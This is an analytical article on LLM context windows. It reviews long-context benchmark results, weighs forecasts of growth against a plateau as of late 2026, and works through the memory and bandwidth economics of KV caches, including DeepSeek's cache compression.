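That seems right for this task, but it isn't clear how far the result carries over to others. Meta's score rose by 43 points between two versions of Muse Spark, and the company's model page doesn't explain why. Training on similar retrieval tasks could produce a jump like that without helping much elsewhere. OpenAI's figures are the best the model achieved at any reasoning setting, so a customer using a cheaper setting may get worse results.

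These scores make Chroma's findings partly out of date. The eight-needle test resembles Chroma's distractor experiment, because the model has to ignore seven similar passages. The strongest models now lose little accuracy on it, even near a million tokens. The scores are weaker evidence of how well models find answers worded differently from the question. In MRCR, the user describes the passage by its subject and its place in the order, so the model doesn't have to recognize that two differently worded sentences are about the same thing. MRCR is the only long-context test that OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra and the only one that Meta lists for Muse Spark 1.3.

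### Tasks that need the whole input

GraphWalks is harder than a retrieval test. It fills the context window with a list of which nodes in a network point to which. Each node is named by a string of random-looking characters. In the "parents" task, the model must find every node that points directly to a given one. In the breadth-first search task, it must find every node exactly a certain number of steps from a given one, so it has to look up one set of links, use the results to look up the next, and so on. The score, called F1, is high only if the model finds most of the right nodes and lists few wrong ones.

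Anthropic published these results in June 2026, in its system card for Claude Mythos 5. The last column applies Epoch AI's method to the two breadth-first scores, with F1 in place of accuracy:

| Model | Parents, 256,000 → 1 million tokens | Breadth-first search, 256,000 → 1 million tokens | Estimated 80% length on breadth-first search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.96 → 97.5 | 91.1 → 79.4 | 0.9 million |
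| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.9 → 95.5 | 85.7 → 74.3 | 0.5 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.3 → 83.3 | 85.9 → 68.1 | 0.4 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.1 → 58.5 | 73.7 → 45.4 | 0.2 million |

Every model did worse on the longer inputs, and all of them lost more than 11 points on the search task. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 was almost perfect at finding parent nodes, but its search score fell below 80. The likely reason is that errors build up over the several steps of a search. If the model misses a node early on, it may also miss everything that follows from it.

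Usable length depends heavily on the choice of 80 as the threshold. With a threshold of 90, the usable length of Mythos 5 on the search task would be about 0.3 million tokens instead of 0.9 million. Even 90 may be too low for work where a single missed link matters, such as tracing the effects of a change through a large program.

Comparing scores between companies is less reliable than comparing them among Claude models. OpenAI measured GPT-5.5's scores itself, while Anthropic corrected an ambiguity in the scoring and reworded the search prompt when it tested its models. Outsiders can't repeat the longest tests on Claude because the problems are slightly longer than the million tokens its public interface accepts. As Chroma points out, a longer GraphWalks input also contains a bigger network, so the falling scores reflect both the added length and a harder problem.

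Anthropic then stopped reporting GraphWalks in its system cards. The long-context sections for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Claude Fable 5.1 in September contain only ProgramBench, as Anthropic's contents list for the July card shows. In this test, an agent gets a compiled program, which people can't easily read, and its documentation. The agent has to write new source code that behaves the same way, and hidden tests check the result. The programs range from small command-line tools to large systems such as the database SQLite.

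On ProgramBench, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden tests, ahead of Fable 5 with 86.3% and Opus 5 with 85.4%. Anthropic considers the benchmark a strong measure of long-context coding because attempts use up to the full million tokens and the work is close to what customers do. It is more realistic than searching a network of random names. But the published scores aren't broken down by length, so it's unclear whether the model works less well at 900,000 tokens than at 100,000. A higher score could also come from better programming rather than better use of long contexts.

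The change leaves the leading companies without a shared recent test. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra has no MRCR scores for Gemini 3.8 Flash or any Claude model, and Anthropic's newest long-context results can't be converted into an 80% length.

### Usable length as a share of the window

Dividing the 80% length by the maximum window shows how much of the window a model can use on a given test:

| Model | Test | 80% length (tokens) | Maximum window | Share |
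|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | Epoch AI's two tests | 6,855 | 2 million | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, April 2025 | Epoch AI's two tests | 464 | 10 million | 0.005% |
| o3, April 2025 | Epoch AI's two tests | 125,941 | 200,000 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | Epoch AI's two tests | 876,930 | 1 million | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | MRCR, eight needles | about 8,000 | 1 million | 0.8% |
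| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | GraphWalks, breadth-first search | about 900,000 | 1 million | 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | MRCR v2, eight needles | at least 512,000 | 1.05 million | at least 49% |

The last figure is a minimum. GPT-6 Astra averaged 96.3% on inputs between 512,000 and a million tokens, so it probably stays above 80% almost up to its input limit of 922,000.

No single percentage describes how much of their advertised window the models in this table can use. The share ranges from 0.005% to 90%, and for the same Gemini model it was 88% on one measure and 0.8% on another. CodingFleet cites a rule of thumb that models can reliably use 50–65%, but its own figures vary widely with the task. Gemini 3 found a single needle 99% of the time at a million tokens, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% on eight needles.

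Usable length has been catching up with the maximum window, and on retrieval tasks the best models can now use nearly all of it. In 2024 and early 2025, models couldn't use much of the extra length even on fairly easy tests. By early 2026, the best models could find a single distinctive passage in a million tokens, and they can now also pick the right passage out of several similar ones. A longer window would therefore let models use more text on these tasks.

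On multi-step tasks, the gap has narrowed, but there is less room to lengthen windows without making results unreliable. Mythos 5 loses about 6 points on the GraphWalks search each time the input doubles. If that continued past a million tokens, it would score about 74 at 2 million and 60 at 10 million, even if Anthropic had trained it for such lengths. A larger window would then let the model read more text but make its conclusions less reliable, unless the next models improve as much as Mythos 5 did over its predecessors.

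## Predictions of further growth and of a plateau

Forecasters who expected the longest windows to stay near a million tokens have been right so far. At the end of 2025, Kai Williams of Understanding AI gave this an 80% chance for 2026. With less than four weeks of the year left, the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all have windows of about a million tokens. People who expect much longer windows, including the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, mostly gave no dates, so they could still be right.

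The arguments for growth and for a plateau could both be right for years, because they are often about different questions. Those who expect growth mainly argue that longer windows are possible and would be valuable, while those who expect a plateau mainly argue that companies won't sell them, because they cost too much or because few customers need them.

### The case for growth

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in February 2026 that there was "nothing preventing longer contexts from working". He was speaking in a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel had asked how a model could learn a job the way an employee does over six months, and Amodei offered longer context as one of several ideas. A developer has to train the model on longer inputs and then work out how to serve inputs of that length to customers. Amodei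 described both as engineering problems and said Anthropic was working on them.

Patel raised two objections. Windows had hardly grown since GPT-4 Turbo, and users reported that models got worse when the input was very long.

On the first point, Amodei said the difficulty is memory. The provider has to store the whole KV cache on its chips and move data around to make room for it. On the second, he said a model can lose accuracy if the developer trains it on short inputs and then serves it on longer ones.

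Later results fit his second answer better than his first. GPT-6 Astra and Muse Spark 1.3 improved greatly on long retrieval tests while their windows stayed the same, so poor accuracy on long inputs was not a fixed limit. Neither company has said that longer training inputs caused the improvement. Anthropic has released several models since February, but still none has a window above a million tokens.

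Amodei did not give a length, date or probability. The figures of 10 million and 100 million tokens in that conversation came from Patel's question. Amodei said he no longer follows the details of how engineers manage the memory. His remarks are good evidence that Anthropic knew of no fundamental obstacle, but they are little help in predicting when longer windows will go on sale.

OpenAI held a town hall for developers on January 26, 2026 (ASCII.jp, 2026). At the end, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the audience to imagine a model with 100 times the context length, 100 times the speed and a hundredth of the cost, and added that OpenAI would get there, according to Wallstreetcn's *"We really messed up"! Ultraman rarely live-streams "reflection"* (2026). His exact wording is uncertain because the article's English text is a translation back from Chinese, which turned Altman's name into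 "Ultraman".

The substance is probably right, because a second account agrees. *Sam Altman's AI Combinator* (Latent.Space, 2026) says that swyx, one of the newsletter's editors, asked Altman a question at the event. Six weeks later, the newsletter also reported that Altman had said windows would get 100 times longer.

Altman set no date for this, though at the same event he predicted that intelligence at the level of GPT-5.2 would cost at least 100 times less by the end of 2027. GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens, so a window 100 times as long would be 40 million tokens. OpenAI's current window of 1.05 million tokens is 2.6 times as long as GPT-5.2's.

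If costs fall as predicted, the savings could help pay for longer windows. A hundredfold saving would pay for an input 100 times as long if the cost of a request grows in proportion to its length, but only 10 times as long if it grows with the square of the length. These are upper estimates, since much of the saving at a given level of intelligence usually comes from using smaller models, which may not handle long inputs as well.

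Epoch AI went furthest. In an essay from the second half of 2025, it considered what would follow if models could take in 10 billion tokens and the hardware and algorithms made this practical. The figure is hypothetical, and Epoch AI gave no date for it. But it cited its own measurement of 30-fold annual growth and wrote that the consequences could arrive very soon even if growth continued at a fraction of that pace.

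Epoch AI's main argument is that a window could hold a worker's experience. Suppose an agent records its work as two screenshots a second, at 250 tokens each. That uses 500 tokens a second, so

1,000,000 / 500 = 2,000 seconds

and a million tokens last about half an hour. Ten million last nearly six hours, and 10 billion last about eight months of continuous recording, or almost three years of eight-hour working days.

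Text requires far fewer tokens. Epoch AI assumes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day and thinks another 60,000, which it rounds up to a total of 100,000, or about 36 million a year. It therefore suggests that a window of about 40 million tokens might hold many months of experience, if text and speech capture what matters. That is close to Altman's multiple and 1/250 of the 10 billion tokens in the thought experiment.

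According to the essay, developers also have their own reason to want longer windows. They increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Longer windows would allow longer attempts, so models could train on tasks that take weeks. Longer windows would also help models check each other's long answers and build new practice tasks.

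Epoch AI noted two obstacles to further growth. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had chosen not to release a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a 10-million-token context window because it cost too much to run, and research slows down when each experiment takes weeks. Epoch AI judged that neither problem looked insurmountable, but it gave no probability.

The rapid growth of memory in AI servers is another argument for longer context windows. The servers that ran most models in early 2025 had about 1 terabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). One of Nvidia's GB200 racks has 14 terabytes, and a later design, planned to reach data centers around 2028, would have 147. A provider that can't practically store a cache of 15 million tokens today might do so easily then. That many tokens would hold 500 days of work at 30,000 tokens a day.

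Usable length rose sharply in 2026, which is early evidence for this argument. If models couldn't learn to use longer inputs, usable length should have stalled despite the better hardware. The argument's weakness is that providers can instead use new memory to run larger models or serve more customers at once, and they have evidently preferred to do so since May 2024.

The growth rate matters more than the starting point in deciding when any of these lengths would arrive. Starting from a million tokens in December 2026, leading models would reach them as follows:

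| Window length | At 2.5 times a year | At 10 times a year | At 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million tokens | mid-2029 | end of 2027 | August 2027 |
| 40 million tokens | end of 2030 | mid-2028 | early 2028 |
| 100 million tokens | end of 2031 | end of 2028 | April 2028 |
| 10 billion tokens | end of 2036 | end of 2030 | August 2029 |

The first rate is the average since 2018, and the other two are the low end and the center of Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 to 2025. Even at the slowest rate, context windows would hold months of text-based work by about 2030. But the leading models' windows have not grown at any of these rates since May 2024, and each year of plateau makes every date in the table a year later.

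### The case for a plateau

Williams's forecast is the most precise on either side. It covers general-purpose frontier models through the end of 2026 and includes a probability. His reasons were that longer windows run into limits of the transformer design, and that for most tasks models can do now, a shorter window is cheaper and works just as well. He allowed that some models built for coding might be an exception and get longer windows so that they could read a whole codebase.

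Williams based the first reason on an earlier article in the same newsletter, Understanding AI. The article explained that the attention work for each new token grows with the number of tokens already in the window, so a session with 10 times as many tokens needs about 100 times as much computing. Companies had kept ahead of this growth for a while with better algorithms and bigger data centers, but nobody had found a workable replacement for attention.

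One of the newsletter's guest forecasters agreed with the prediction for a different reason, arguing in a comment that companies now gain more from managing a context as it fills up than from lengthening it. The guest cited the compaction tools in Claude Code and in OpenAI's API. By this reasoning, windows could stay at a million tokens even if longer ones became cheap.

On March 13, 2026, the day Anthropic made its million-token window generally available, the newsletter Latent.Space said it was willing to bet that windows would not rise meaningfully above a million tokens in the next two years. It presented this as a direct answer to Altman's hundredfold increase. It argued that a worldwide shortage of memory, both HBM and the ordinary kind, leaves providers without enough memory to hold longer contexts.

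Latent.Space would lose this bet even if windows grew only at the average rate of 2.5 times a year. At that rate, they would have reached about 2 million tokens by now and would pass 6 million by March 2028. However, Latent.Space gave no odds, and because it didn't define "meaningfully", it is unclear whether a return to the 2 million tokens that Google offered in 2024 would count. The bet must be about leading models, because Llama 4 Scout already had a window of 10 million tokens when Latent.Space made the bet.

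On the Latent.Space podcast, swyx went further and said that a million tokens would be the limit for five or ten years. The guest, semiconductor analyst Doug O'Laughlin, thought this was probably right, but added that the market would probably find a way to supply more memory. That new supply would end a plateau caused by the shortage.

O'Laughlin's own prediction was about who would get long windows. He imagined OpenAI giving free ChatGPT users a window of perhaps a thousand tokens and charging 100 times more for a million. He compared a million-token window to a mansion and guessed that companies might start rationing context in 2027.

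Prices have mostly moved the other way. The same issue of the newsletter reported that Anthropic had dropped its extra charge for long inputs, and even its cheap Claude Haiku 5.5 now has a million-token window. Codex and Cowork do ration context in a milder way, by compacting the history well before it reaches the model's maximum. But customers aren't paying 100 times more for a long window, and O'Laughlin's prediction would require a much worse shortage than the companies' prices suggest.

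Reiner Pope, who used to design AI chips at Google and now runs the chip startup MatX, gave the most technical argument for a plateau. In a lecture for Patel in spring 2026, he concluded that going far beyond today's lengths would cost too much, because chips have to read the whole KV cache from memory for every new token and memory isn't getting much faster. He saw no good way around this. Sparse attention helps a lot, he said, but companies may already be using it, and a model that attends to too little of the text gives worse answers.

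Pope supported this with the history of context windows. He said they rose quickly from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 and then stayed there, which suggested to him that companies had found the length at which costs balance. That range was out of date by the time of the lecture, when Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were all selling windows of about a million tokens. Patel asked during the lecture why no company offered more than a million.

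Pope's conclusion could still be right despite the mistake, since windows have also stayed flat at a million tokens. But his calculation of the costs is better evidence for it than the history of window lengths, because the lengths companies sell don't reliably show where a cost limit lies. Someone who inferred the limit from Anthropic's models in 2025 would have put it at 200,000 tokens, but Anthropic then raised its standard window fivefold and removed the surcharge.

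Pope also has a business interest in the subject because his company, MatX, makes chips that compete with Nvidia's. Patel disclosed that he has invested in MatX. This interest wouldn't obviously bias Pope toward predicting a plateau, since a company with a new chip would gain at least as much from telling customers that the memory problem can be solved.

### The record by December 2026

The oldest forecast that can be checked also came from Altman, who met about 20 developers in 2023. One of them, Habib (2023), published notes of the meeting as *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*. Habib reported that OpenAI windows of 100,000 to a million tokens seemed plausible that year, but that anything longer would need a research breakthrough because OpenAI had not overcome the quadratic growth of attention. OpenAI was also so short of chips that it couldn't give more customers the 32,000-token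 version of GPT-4.

The first part came true, though only just, with the 128,000 tokens of GPT-4 Turbo that November.

The second part is harder to judge. Google went beyond a million tokens within months, reaching 2 million in May 2024, and whether that took a breakthrough depends on what counts as one. The remark has held up surprisingly well for OpenAI, whose longest window three years later is still at the top of the range that Altman considered possible without new research. Habib's notes are a second-hand account and may simplify what Altman said.

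Williams's forecast is almost certain to come true, though the reasoning around it was less accurate. He also wrote that general-purpose models would keep about the same windows, but OpenAI and Anthropic both lengthened theirs to about a million tokens during the year. The longest window among the leaders did not change. His exception for coding models didn't affect the result, since he limited the forecast to general-purpose models.

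One common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome. Counting a success as 1, Williams gets

(1 − 0.8)² = 0.04

where 0 is perfect and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25. A single result can't show whether Williams's 80% was well judged.

In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA wrote that the field might finally reach a basic solution to long context that year, as AI Central's *The Memory Problem* reports. Their method compresses the input into the model's weights as the model reads, so the delay doesn't grow with the length of the text. At 2 million tokens, it ran 35 times as fast as full attention on an NVIDIA H100 chip.

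No leading model has offered a longer window since. A solution could still have arrived, because a method that stores text in the weights might never be listed as a longer window in a model's specifications. The researchers wrote only that a solution "might" arrive, so no outcome could prove them wrong.

| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, reported by Habib: 100,000 to 1 million tokens plausible in 2023 | 2023 | Right, near the low end |
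| Rickard: doubling every year | 2023 | Right for late 2026, mostly by luck |
| Rickard: doubling every two years | 2023 | Too low, by a factor of about 3 |
| Epoch AI's trend of 30 times a year, if extended | 2025 | Far too high |
| Williams: leading general-purpose models stay near 1 million in 2026 (80%) | December 2025 | Right, with under four weeks left |
| NVIDIA researchers: a basic solution might arrive in 2026 | January 2026 | Too vague to score |
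| Altman: windows 100 times longer, no date | January 2026 | Open; 2.6 times longer so far |
| Amodei: nothing prevents longer contexts from working | February 2026 | Open; no length or date given |
| Latent.Space: no meaningful rise above 1 million by March 2028 | March 2026 | Holding, with 15 months left |
| swyx: about 1 million for five or ten years | by March 2026 | Holding, but has hardly begun |
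| O'Laughlin: rationing of context, perhaps in 2027 | by March 2026 | Open; prices point the other way |
| Pope: going far beyond today's lengths costs too much | spring 2026 | Holding; no date given |

The plateau forecasts do better in the table partly because they covered stated periods and could be confirmed when those periods ended, while growth forecasts without dates remain open. But Google had a 10-million-token context window working in research in 2024, so a single company could end the plateau by selling what it can already build.

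The next clear test is the Latent.Space bet. If a leading general-purpose model goes on sale with a 10-million-token context window before March 2028, Latent.Space loses, and Pope's claim that such lengths cost too much becomes hard to defend unless the price is very high. If none does, windows will have stayed near a million tokens for four years, through at least one more generation of hardware, and it will be hard to call the plateau temporary.

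### What the forecasters disagree about

Amodei and Pope both think the main difficulty with longer context windows is storing and reading the KV cache. Amodei expects engineers to deal with it, while Pope thinks the speed of memory makes much longer windows too expensive whatever the engineers do. Whether windows keep growing depends on how much memory each token takes up, and on whether faster memory or smaller caches arrive first.

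The people who expect a plateau disagree about how much computation limits context windows. Understanding AI treats the quadratic growth of attention computation as the basic obstacle. Pope calls it a minor factor that becomes noticeable only at millions of tokens. If Pope is right, methods that reduce attention computation will lengthen windows only if they also reduce memory reads.

Training is the part of Amodei's argument with the least public evidence. Patel suggested that longer inputs would mean training on fewer examples with the same amount of computing, but moved on before Amodei could answer. Epoch AI's worry about slow experiments also suggests that training could be an obstacle. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said that it is much harder to improve models when each response takes three hours.

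Demand for longer windows depends on what people would put in them, and estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's figures come to about 2 million tokens for a month of working days of text and about 300 million for a month of screenshots. In the lecture with Pope, Patel put a month of work at 100 million. Doubling today's windows would be enough for the month of text, but even Altman's 40 million tokens would hold only about three days of screenshots. Williams doubts that most current tasks need longer windows.

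The last disagreement is whether models will need long windows to learn on the job. Amodei thinks learning within the window may be nearly enough, which would make longer windows more valuable. Methods like NVIDIA's would instead put new knowledge into the weights. If they work well, windows could stay at a million tokens while models retain far more.

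## Whether memory sets a ceiling

Memory makes longer windows more expensive, but it doesn't set a fixed limit on their length. The expense depends mostly on how many bytes the KV cache uses per token, which varies widely between models. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, needs about 516,000 bytes per token. A model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September 2026 needs 890 bytes, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). At a million tokens per user, one user of the Llama model fills the memory of almost two of Nvidia's newest AI chips, while a single chip has enough memory for about 300 users of the DeepSeek model.

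### The size of the cache

A model stores a key and a value for every token in every attention layer. Each layer runs several copies of the attention calculation side by side, called heads, and the heads can have separate keys and values or share them. The cache size is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. "KV heads" is the number of separate sets of keys and values in a layer, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, 8 KV heads and a head dimension of 128, and it normally stores each number in 2 bytes:

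2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes

So a token that takes up about four bytes as text takes up half a megabyte in the cache. A million tokens need 0.52 terabytes, and 100 million need 52 terabytes. Llama's own window is only 128,000 tokens, which need about 66 gigabytes. Meta had already cut the cache to a sixteenth of the size by having 128 heads share those 8 sets of keys and values.

The formula gives a size per token, so the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. AI Central's *The Context Window* wrongly says that doubling the window can quadruple the memory. Doubling the input quadruples the number of comparisons in full attention, but the chip can discard each comparison after using it and has to keep only the keys and values.

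### How DeepSeek made it smaller

DeepSeek publishes its designs, so outsiders can follow how its cache shrank. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash, that merge neighboring tokens into shared cache entries. About half the layers store one entry for every 4 tokens, and most of the others store one for every 128. According to vLLM, a project that makes software for running models, each entry in the first kind of layer is a weighted sum of 8 tokens and starts 4 tokens after the previous one, so neighboring entries overlap. Every layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since nearby text usually matters most.

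DeepSeek estimates that V4's cache at a million tokens is about 2% of the size of the cache in a common design with 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. For V4-Pro, which has 61 layers, that comes to about 5,000 bytes per token, or 5 gigabytes for a million tokens.

V4.1-Flash reduces almost every factor in the formula. One entry of 512 numbers serves as both key and value for all the heads in a layer. Only 4 of the 40 layers store entries for the whole text. Another 34 reuse what those four have stored, and the first two look only at the latest 128 tokens. The model stores each number in half a byte, plus one byte for every 16 numbers to record their scale. An entry therefore takes 256 + 32 = 288 bytes. Each also has a 68-byte search key, which helps the model pick the entries worth reading, for a total of 356. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two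 tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token:

3 × 356/2 + 356 = 890 bytes per token

| Model | Year | Cache per token (bytes) | 1 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 516,000 | 516 GB | 52 TB |
| DeepSeek-V1 | 2023 | 389,000 | 389 GB | 39 TB |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2025 | about 50,000 | 50 GB | 5 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | about 5,000 | 5 GB | 0.5 TB |
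| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | about 3,600 | 3.6 GB | 0.36 TB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 890 | 0.89 GB | 0.09 TB |

The last column is hypothetical, because none of these models accepts more than a million tokens. The figures for V1, V3.2 and V4-Flash come from ratios DeepSeek reports between its models.

From DeepSeek's V1 in late 2023 to V4.1-Flash, the cache per token shrank 437-fold, or about ninefold a year. That is much faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth of leading models' windows since 2018. The cache can't keep shrinking at that pace for long, because DeepSeek has already cut the number of layers that store a full-length cache to four and the size of each stored number to half a byte, and neither can fall much further.

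It's less clear how much the compression reduces accuracy. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, and that storing numbers in half a byte did little harm. But V4.1-Flash also has almost twice as many weights and was trained on about 40% more text, and those gains could hide a loss from compression. A model that merges tokens might do well on most tasks and still miss an exact figure in a long contract.

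Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the cache sizes of their leading models. They may have found similar savings or decided that the savings aren't worth the loss of detail.

### Holding the cache and rereading it

A chip needs enough memory to hold the cache and enough bandwidth to read it. With full attention, the chip must reread the whole cache for every token it writes.

Nvidia's newest rack, Vera Rubin, has 72 chips with 288 gigabytes of HBM each, or about 21 terabytes in all. Llama 3.1 405B's weights take up 0.8 terabytes, which leaves room for the caches of 38 users with a million tokens each, or about 385 users with 100,000 tokens each. With V4.1-Flash, the rack would have enough memory for more than 20,000 users with a million tokens each, though other limits would apply well before that.

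Each Rubin chip can read 19.2 terabytes a second, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). Reading all of its memory once therefore takes

288 GB / 19,200 GB per second = 0.015 seconds

Even a user whose cache filled every chip in the rack could get a new token every 15 milliseconds, or about 67 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read. The model can therefore write quickly even with a very long input, but the output is expensive because one user ties up chips that could otherwise serve many.

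Adding racks doesn't get around this. A provider can put a model's early layers on one rack and its later layers on another, so that each chip stores the cache for fewer layers. But a single group of users would then keep only one rack busy at a time. To keep both busy, the provider has to run two groups at once, so each chip holds half the layers for twice as many users. The blogger jianyuh, in notes on Pope's lecture, shows that the two effects cancel exactly. With P racks,

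cache per chip = (P × users per group × cache per user) / (P × chips per rack)

and P drops out. More racks let a provider serve more people, but each person's cache costs as much as before.

### Pope's estimate from Gemini's prices

Pope tried to estimate the size of Gemini's cache from Google's prices. In the lecture transcript, Dwarkesh Patel's *Reiner Pope*, Patel says that Gemini 3.1 costs 50% more when a request exceeds 200,000 tokens. Pope assumed that Google raises the price at about the length where memory starts to limit the chips' performance.

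He compared two times. To write one token, the chip has to do the arithmetic for all the active parameters, which are the weights the model uses for any one token. It also has to read the user's cache:

compute time = active parameters / computing rate

memory time = length × cache bytes per token / memory bandwidth

The chip does both at once, so the slower one sets the pace. It also has to read the weights, but it does so once for a whole batch of users, and Pope left this out because the cost per user is small in a large batch. At short lengths the arithmetic takes longer, and beyond some length the cache takes longer. Setting the two times equal at 200,000 tokens gives

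cache bytes per token = active parameters / (length × computing rate / memory bandwidth)

Pope guessed that the model has 100 billion active parameters and took the ratio of computing rate to memory bandwidth as 300:

100 billion / (200,000 × 300) ≈ 1,670 bytes

Beyond 200,000 tokens, memory time grows in proportion to length while compute time stays nearly the same. Memory time is therefore 5 times compute time at a million tokens, 50 times at 10 million and 500 times at 100 million. This is why Pope thinks going far beyond today's lengths would cost too much.

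The factors of 5 and 500 depend only on where the two times are equal, and Google's price is weak evidence of where that is. Pope said the match might not be exact. If it were, a 50% surcharge would cover Google's costs at 300,000 tokens but fall far short at a million, where the cost would be five times as high. Google might accept this because few requests are that long, or because its profit margin covers the difference. Anthropic no longer charges extra for long inputs. By Pope's reasoning, its two times would be equal at a million tokens or more, and memory time at 100 million tokens would be at most 100 times compute time.

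The estimate of 1,670 bytes also relies on a guess at the number of active parameters, and doubling that number would double the estimate. Pope got his figure of 300 by counting each weight as half a byte, but the formula uses the number of multiplications per byte of bandwidth, which is 600. Correcting this halves the estimate to about 830 bytes.

Either figure is plausible. DeepSeek's 890 bytes, published months after the lecture, show that a capable model can work with a cache that small, but not that Gemini does. Pope's formula also assumes that the chip reads the whole cache each time. With sparse attention, the chip reads only part of it, so memory time grows more slowly than his factors suggest.

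### What a factor of 500 would cost

A 500-fold increase matters less if the starting cost is tiny. Pope mentions a rental price of about $2 an hour for a chip. At that price, and with the bandwidth of a Rubin chip fully used, reading the cache would cost:

| Cache design | Chip time per output token, 1 million tokens of context | Cost per million output tokens, 1 million tokens of context | Cost per million output tokens, 100 million tokens of context |
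|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27 milliseconds | $15 | $1,500 |
| Pope's estimate for Gemini | 0.09 milliseconds | $0.05 | $5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.05 milliseconds | $0.03 | $2.60 |

A window of 100 million tokens would be too expensive for almost any use with Llama's cache, but with the cache size Pope estimated for Gemini, output would cost about $5 per million tokens. OpenAI charges twice that for input to GPT-6 Astra, and companies usually charge several times more for output than for input.

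These are minimum costs. A new Rubin chip probably rents for several times $2 an hour, and real systems don't use all of their bandwidth. The figures also leave out prefill, which would be a large expense at 100 million tokens. But even if reading the cache cost ten times as much, or $50 per million output tokens, some customers would pay that for a model that could draw on years of a company's documents. Pope's numbers therefore don't show that memory bandwidth rules out a window that long.

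His argument is stronger when chips are scarce. In the time a chip takes to generate one token with 100 million tokens of context, it could generate up to 500 tokens for customers with short inputs. A provider with more customers than it can serve loses the income from those tokens when it takes the long request. That lost income makes the request cost more than the chip's rental price, so the provider would have to charge hundreds of times its normal price to break even. On this reading, the shortage limits window length, and the limit would ease if supply caught up with demand.

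Pope heads a chip company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. This matters more for his judgment that there is no good way around the limit than for his equations, which anyone can check.

### Moving the cache to cheaper memory

A cache has to be in HBM only while the model is writing. When a user stops to think, or an agent waits for a program to finish, the provider can move the cache to the server's ordinary memory, solid-state drives or hard disks, and bring it back later.

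Pope's rule was to store the cache in a kind of memory that takes roughly as long to read from end to end as the cache will sit unused. This keeps costs down because the provider makes balanced use of the memory's capacity and speed. Pope put the read time at about 20 milliseconds for HBM, 1 to 10 seconds for ordinary memory, a minute for solid-state drives and an hour for spinning disks, though all but the first were rough guesses. Some companies sell prompt caching for periods of five minutes and one hour. Pope inferred that they were using solid-state drives for the first and spinning disks for the second, and was surprised that anyone still used disks for this.

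DeepSeek says it keeps the compressed long-range cache on solid-state drives for at least 72 hours, so a user who comes back the next day doesn't have to pay for the model to read everything again. In V4, nearly half of this stored data was uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens at various points in each conversation. DeepSeek found that users almost never needed these again after a few minutes. V4.1-Flash keeps them briefly in ordinary memory and, if they are gone when needed, recomputes an approximate version from the last 128 tokens. Together with the smaller long-range cache, this cut the stored data to an eighth.

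A small cache is also practical to move to and from storage. A fast solid-state drive reads about 10 gigabytes a second, so loading a million-token cache takes 52 seconds for Llama 3.1 405B but less than a tenth of a second for V4.1-Flash. Even 100 million tokens in DeepSeek's format would load in about 9 seconds.

Keeping the cache on a drive doesn't help while a model is writing with full attention, because Llama would need those 52 seconds for every token of its answer. Sparse attention could let a model leave most of the cache in cheaper memory and fetch only the selected entries, but DeepSeek still keeps the whole long-range cache in HBM during generation. So cheaper storage mainly lets a provider store many long conversations between replies, while the conversations in progress still have to share the limited HBM.

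### How fast the hardware is improving

The amount of memory that closely linked chips can share has grown very quickly:

| System | Year | Linked chips | Total HBM | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 2022 | 8 | 0.64 TB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB200 rack | 2025 | 72 | 14 TB | 8 TB/s |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin rack | late 2026 | 72 | 21 TB | 19.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra rack, as announced | 2027 | 144 | 147 TB | – |

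Total memory rose 32-fold in four years. Much of this came from linking 72 chips instead of 8, which makes room for very long caches but doesn't make them cheaper, because the provider pays for every chip. Bandwidth per chip is a better guide to cost, and it grew by a factor of about 1.5 a year. If the price of a chip-hour and the design of caches didn't change, windows could grow at the same rate without raising the cost of reading the cache. Going from a million tokens to 10 million would then take five to six years.

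DeepSeek's compression has therefore done far more to relieve the memory limit than new chips have. Pope's remark that HBM isn't getting hugely better is fair for any single year, but it leaves out reductions in the memory each token needs.

Rubin's bandwidth has also fallen short of Nvidia's plans. Nvidia originally listed it at 22 terabytes a second and lowered the figure to 19.2 without an announcement, according to Nexithon Technologies. The memory capacity stayed the same. *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (Amir, 2026) also reported that Nvidia had edited its specifications.

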